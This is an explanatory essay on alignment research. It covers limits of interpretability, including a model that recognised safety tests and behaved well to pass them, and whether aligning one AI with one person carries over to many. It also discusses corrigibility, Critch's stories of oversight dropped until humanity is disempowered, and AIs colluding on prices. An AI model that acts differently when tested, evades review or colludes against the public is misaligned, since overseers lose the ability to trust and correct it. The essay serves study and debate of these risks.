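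Sometimes a very incomplete understanding of a model is enough for the job. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was happening in the model.

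This is good evidence for Shimi's combination. The tool was crude, but the researchers had a clear idea of what might be misleading them and looked for it. It is weaker evidence that the intervention fixed the tests, because it only partly removed the problem, and the true rate could have been higher than 8%.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Google DeepMind used the Sonnet case to explain why Nanda's team had changed direction. Disappointed with progress on reverse-engineering whole networks, the team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to "pragmatic" work on specific safety problems. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and managed to reduce their error, but could not tell what a smaller, nonzero error meant for safety. Shimi's question applies here because the researchers knew what a perfect solution would give them, but not what they could do with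 a better imperfect one. They now measure progress by whether a method helps with a concrete task, and regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

A few days later, Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working. Future AI will probably be very different from today's, so he prefers knowledge that will still apply over a fix that happens to work now. His evidence of progress is that researchers can now explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen internal components. In 2022, a behaviour of similar complexity took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The comparison is less direct because the newer result comes from small models built to be easier to understand. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero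 on the strictest measures and that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter replied that the goal is unattainable even if we only want to answer one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, we would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the AI that made the answer wrong, which again means understanding the whole AI. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that deeper understanding should be harder for a model to evade. Neither Gao nor his defender claims that interpretability would be enough for alignment. They want some researchers to keep trying for full understanding while others work on something else, as Shimi also recommended.

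Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. People who only read what a model writes will therefore miss more, so they will have more need of tools for looking inside it, even though these are still incomplete.

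The best recent news for the ambitious side comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposed that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are tangled. Cammarata now thinks that a well-known neuron, which seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of cat faces and the fronts of cars, was responding to a V shape they share. With ordinary improvements to the design of that image model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, and Cammarata believes we can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

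Others are doubtful. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because a person can understand each part of a model without seeing what the parts together allow it to do.

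One comment on Nanda's 2025 argument suggests a way that incomplete understanding might be enough. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive mechanism in it. This plan could pass Shimi's test, because it does not require anyone to understand the last 0.1%. One reply pointed out that explanations so far had covered at most roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Another raised the concern that many pieces that make sense individually could do something unexpected together.

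Goodfire's later work makes the idea a little less remote. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few of the neuron activations in a language model matter much at any time. In one of its results, cited in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Researchers would still have to understand the other 8%, and a small average increase in error could hide a large change in rare situations.

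## Would aligning one AI with one person be enough for many of each?

Shimi's second example, from theoretical alignment research, is the argument that multi-multi alignment (aligning many AIs with many people) reduces to single-single alignment (aligning one AI with one person). The reasoning is that if we fully solved single-single alignment, someone who cared about multi-multi alignment could hand that problem to their AI, which would solve it better than people could.

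Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced this way of counting in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction. They wrote about "delegation" rather than alignment so that their arguments would not depend on an AI having a point of view. Their labels give the number of humans first, so multi/single delegation means many people sharing one AI. A "single human" can also be an institution, if it is unified enough for an AI to treat it as one person.

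Critch and Krueger did not expect a world of one person and one powerful AI to last. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the AI. The creators could also sell copies for profit, and rivals might try to build their own.

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic and a pessimistic view of what would happen next. Optimists can point to the 1987 agreement to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms threw the stock market into chaos. This did not require any algorithm to disobey its owner. They do not predict which view will be right, but think it wise to study the many-party problem in technical detail before it arrives.

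### Obedience and extrapolated volition

To apply his test, Shimi separates two versions of single-single alignment. In the modest version, the AI does what its user asks without killing them. In the ambitious version, it learns and pursues the user's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what the user would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Shimi argues that the reduction works only with the ambitious version, but that we will probably have only the modest one when we need multi-multi alignment. In a footnote, he says that most of the people he has seen defending the reduction research the modest version because it is more tractable. If so, their research would not produce the version that the reduction depends on.

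Yudkowsky introduced CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instruction but does not help him. Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

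Such an extrapolation can go wrong even if the AI is very capable. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. For example, someone might not want a banana if they got one, but complain if they didn't. When there is too much of either, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This is the kind of graceful failure Garrabrant hoped for, but it only works if the AI detects that its extrapolation is unreliable.

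Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humankind as a whole, whereas Shimi writes about one person's CEV. An AI that pursued humankind's CEV would already have to weigh people's wishes against each other. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote for this, and thought that a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If we called this single-single alignment, reducing the many-party problem to it would be trivial, because the definition would already include that problem. With one person's CEV, the reduction is substantial, but whether it holds depends on the person. If no amount of reflection would make someone care about others, an AI aligned with that person wouldn't care about others either.

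Supporters of CEV generally share Shimi's view that it will come late. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes trying it with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align the AI on complicated targets. Yudkowsky has since ruled out CEV for anyone's first attempt at superintelligence.

### Two firms with obedient AIs

Suppose two competing firms are each run by an AI that does exactly what its board asks. Each board tells its AI to beat the other firm. People at both firms review their AI's decisions every week, which is safer but slower. The invented profits below depend on whether the firms keep these reviews.

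| | Firm B keeps reviews | Firm B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps reviews** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A drops reviews** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Each firm earns 2 more by dropping its reviews, whatever the other firm does. Both AIs report this honestly, so both boards drop the reviews, and both firms earn 6 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making the AIs more obedient wouldn't solve it.

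The AIs could also tell their boards that an agreement would be better for both firms. A fine of 3 for dropping the reviews would be enough. If the other firm kept its reviews, a firm would then earn 9 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the other firm dropped its reviews, it would earn 3 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. Obedient AIs could draft such a contract quickly, but they could not guarantee that the boards would honour it, because each AI would follow its board if the board changed its mind.

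A reader raised this problem in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). If people can override any commitment their AI makes, another AI cannot trust it more than it trusts those people. Someone replied that a "treaty AI" which enforces an agreement must not take corrections from either party, which makes it a bit scary. Perhaps a court could correct it instead, but someone would have to build one that both sides trust. The reply treats binding agreements as a separate problem from delegating to an AI. That seems right, and it means that solving the modest version of single-single alignment does not automatically solve the problem of trust.

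The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. If both AIs found they could raise profits by fixing prices together, both boards might be pleased, but their customers would pay more.

Now suppose that each AI pursues the CEV of the person who chairs its board. On reflection, both people might care about their customers and prefer a fair deal to a ruinous race. Their AIs would then look for such a deal without being told to, which is what the ambitious version is supposed to add. But the two people might still disagree after reflection, and CEV would not remove that conflict. Each AI would also need a way to know that the other was not merely pretending to pursue something benevolent.

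### Could the modest version be enough?

One reply to Shimi is that obedient AIs don't have to solve the whole many-party problem themselves if they can help their users solve it. The two firms will probably meet again. Suppose each board keeps its reviews until the other drops its own, and then drops them for good. The first firm to drop its reviews would gain 2 once, then lose 4 in every later round. Neither firm gains overall by doing this if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. AIs that explained this to their boards and monitored the reviews honestly could make cooperation much easier. This would not help if the first betrayal ended the game, as a surprise attack between two states might.

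Another reply is that a modest version could give people more time. In a 2022 discussion of CEV, one participant argued that researchers should first learn to make an AI carry out a limited task safely. The standard example is putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. People could use such an AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI, and then spend decades working out CEV. The other participant doubted that this would be stable, because whoever controlled the AI would become "a kind of world government". So the plan would have to solve a many-party problem before CEV was available to help.

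Christiano's 2017 essay gives a more general reason to think that an imperfect solution can be good enough. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that accepts correction and also helps people find its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Such an AI does not need an exact model of its overseer's preferences. Even with a rough model, it can tell that the overseer would prefer a better model to a worse one, so it helps to improve the model and tries to build successors that are at least as correctable. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path.

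If Christiano is right, single-single alignment is much easier to achieve than the AI that predicts human approval and has no safeguard when a prediction is wrong. Successive corrections might shrink an early 20% error in the AI's picture of what its overseer wants to 10% and then 5%. This would not work if the error were about correction itself, for example if the AI thought its overseer would be happier not knowing about a problem. Christiano expects that mistake to be rare, because it should be fairly easy to predict that people don't want an AI to mislead them. But he grants that an AI that has to learn corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations. Another researcher later argued that corrigibility is not stable at all until someone works out how an AI can keep its motivations while it learns and reflects.

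There has been some technical progress since. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a method for modifying nearly any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates through designated channels, without losing performance. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up.

However, corrigibility pulls an AI towards what its own overseer wants. In the two-firm example, the AIs would keep getting better at serving boards that want to beat each other. Christiano's argument is therefore a good answer to Shimi's worry about an imperfect single-single solution, but it doesn't show that the solution carries over to many people and many AIs.

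### The exchange between Critch and Christiano

Critch and Christiano argued about this step in 2021, the year before Shimi's post. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI causes it. In one, some companies automate their management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer tell whether the companies are serving them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. Critch argues that it doesn't matter much which company does what, because competition keeps the process going, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop it.

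Christiano replied in the comments that the AIs in the story are simply misaligned. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to its board what was happening. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, such an AI should work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

Critch answered that the boards had told their AIs to stop checking in with them. Each board knew that this would make its AI's decisions a little worse, but the meetings were slowing its company down, and the boards had failed to agree that they would all keep holding them. Critch regarded these AIs as highly but imperfectly aligned. Christiano disagreed, because he considered an AI that keeps you happy from day to day while drifting away from what you really want to be a standard example of misalignment.

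Part of this is a disagreement about words. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. Small shortfalls can multiply, as in the stack of predicted humans, and 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero. Christiano's ravine is a reason to doubt that the shortfalls would multiply, since corrections would repair them. Critch considered this answer and had doubts about how wide the ravine is. He also doubted that one can define it without accounting for how other parties bargain. This second objection is better, because the boards in his story choose to weaken the meetings that would have corrected their AIs.

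They also disagreed about how much people who want to keep human values alive would lose to competition. Christiano thought such people would fall behind only very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and you reinvested 95%, your share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple growth model with equal returns for everyone gives a loss of only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch was more worried about the early years, when groups that care only about power might pull ahead and others might copy them to keep up. Christiano asked several times why such groups would have an advantage, and Critch did not give an example that convinced him.

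Christiano and Critch agreed on more than their stories suggest. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI is not automatically good at bargaining, and Critch accepted that better alignment would help. They differed mainly on what an additional researcher should work on. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, so he preferred research on bargaining and cooperation. Christiano thought that few people were working on alignment yet, and that companies might be satisfied with AIs that only appeared to do a good job.

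The researcher Carl Shulman made the strongest case for the modest version in the same discussion. He argued that an AI that won't lie to its users about a coming catastrophe would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die. These powers are few enough to make a deal, and they can force their own companies to comply. Shulman thought that reasonably effective single-single alignment would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk". This answers Shimi's test, since Shulman claims that such alignment is nearly enough without CEV. But his argument relies on leaders listening to the warning and still having time to act. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more.

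### Research on many-party failures since 2022

Krueger and several colleagues developed a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and support. As AIs take over these contributions, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if no AI ever tries to seize power and each company and government is using its AI as intended. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments behind it, but it weakens Shulman's reply, which relies on governments that are able and willing to protect their citizens.

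The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AIs, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in the same year. It divides the failures into conflict, collusion and miscoordination, where AIs want the same thing but get in each other's way. In one experiment, language models that had learned different countries' driving conventions often failed to coordinate on letting an emergency vehicle through, although they shared that goal. This shows that AIs can fail together even when there is no conflict between the people they serve. But it supports common standards more than CEV, since models that could agree on a rule beforehand would presumably do better.

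### What developers now aim for

Shimi predicted that the modest version would come first, and developers' stated aims in 2026 fit that prediction well. On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values, so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

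The document requires more than literal obedience. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or thought more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it must not privately decide what someone "really" wants, or treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. It must also support correction and shutdown.

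OpenAI therefore wants a little of what CEV offers, but leaves the decision with the user. In 2004, Yudkowsky similarly advised that a helpful friend should not act on an extrapolation that the other person would not readily agree with. He thought a superintelligent AI needed different precautions, since without them it might grant Fred a wish that kills him.

Microsoft's aims are similar. In September, it released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the document centres on keeping humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide models from 2027. Anthropic gives somewhat more weight to a model's own values. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution for Anthropic's model, Claude. But a model with good character is still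 very different from one that works out a person's CEV and pursues it.

These are statements of intent, so they aren't evidence that any company has achieved even the modest version. They do show that companies aren't trying for the version the reduction requires, and some would consider it wrong to try. OpenAI's document also ranks the people who instruct a single model. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Such a ranking settles many conflicts between people who share one AI, but not a conflict between two users who each have their own.

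### If human values don't survive being taken apart

One commenter on Shimi's post suggested that the reduction might fail because of human values themselves, rather than the AI or the alignment scheme. Breaking "human values" into simpler parts may leave us with less than we hoped for. The term might refer to a loose collection of things that don't fit together. The commenter saw this as the reverse of saying that something important changes between one person and many.

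For example, suppose Fred is choosing between three jobs, A, B and C, and cares equally about pay, hours and how interesting the work is.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | A | B | C |
| **Hours** | B | C | A |
| **Interest** | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three counts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If this is all there is to Fred's values, he has no best choice, and learning more about the jobs won't change that. The same table can describe three people, each with a clear ranking. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no clear preference even though each member does. Political theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

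Real people can often say how much more they care about pay than hours, which may break the tie. Yudkowsky also included how we would grow up together in the extrapolation, which allows for the possibility that values develop between people. The commenter accepted that CEV might capture the problem, but thought this was partly an empirical question.

If a person's values don't add up to anything definite, there may be no CEV for even a perfect AI to find. An AI built to Yudkowsky's design would then stop and ask for help, while a less careful one would choose an answer arbitrarily and pursue it. This would be a more serious problem for the ambitious version of the reduction than the one Shimi raised, since he granted that perfect single-single alignment would be enough and doubted only that we would get it in time.

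The modest version would be less affected, because an AI can do what Fred asks without a complete theory of what he values. Obedient AIs could also help three people with conflicting rankings take turns or draw lots. But they could not find an outcome that all three would really want, so anyone who hopes modest AIs will later work out the ambitious solution is relying on a solution that may not exist.
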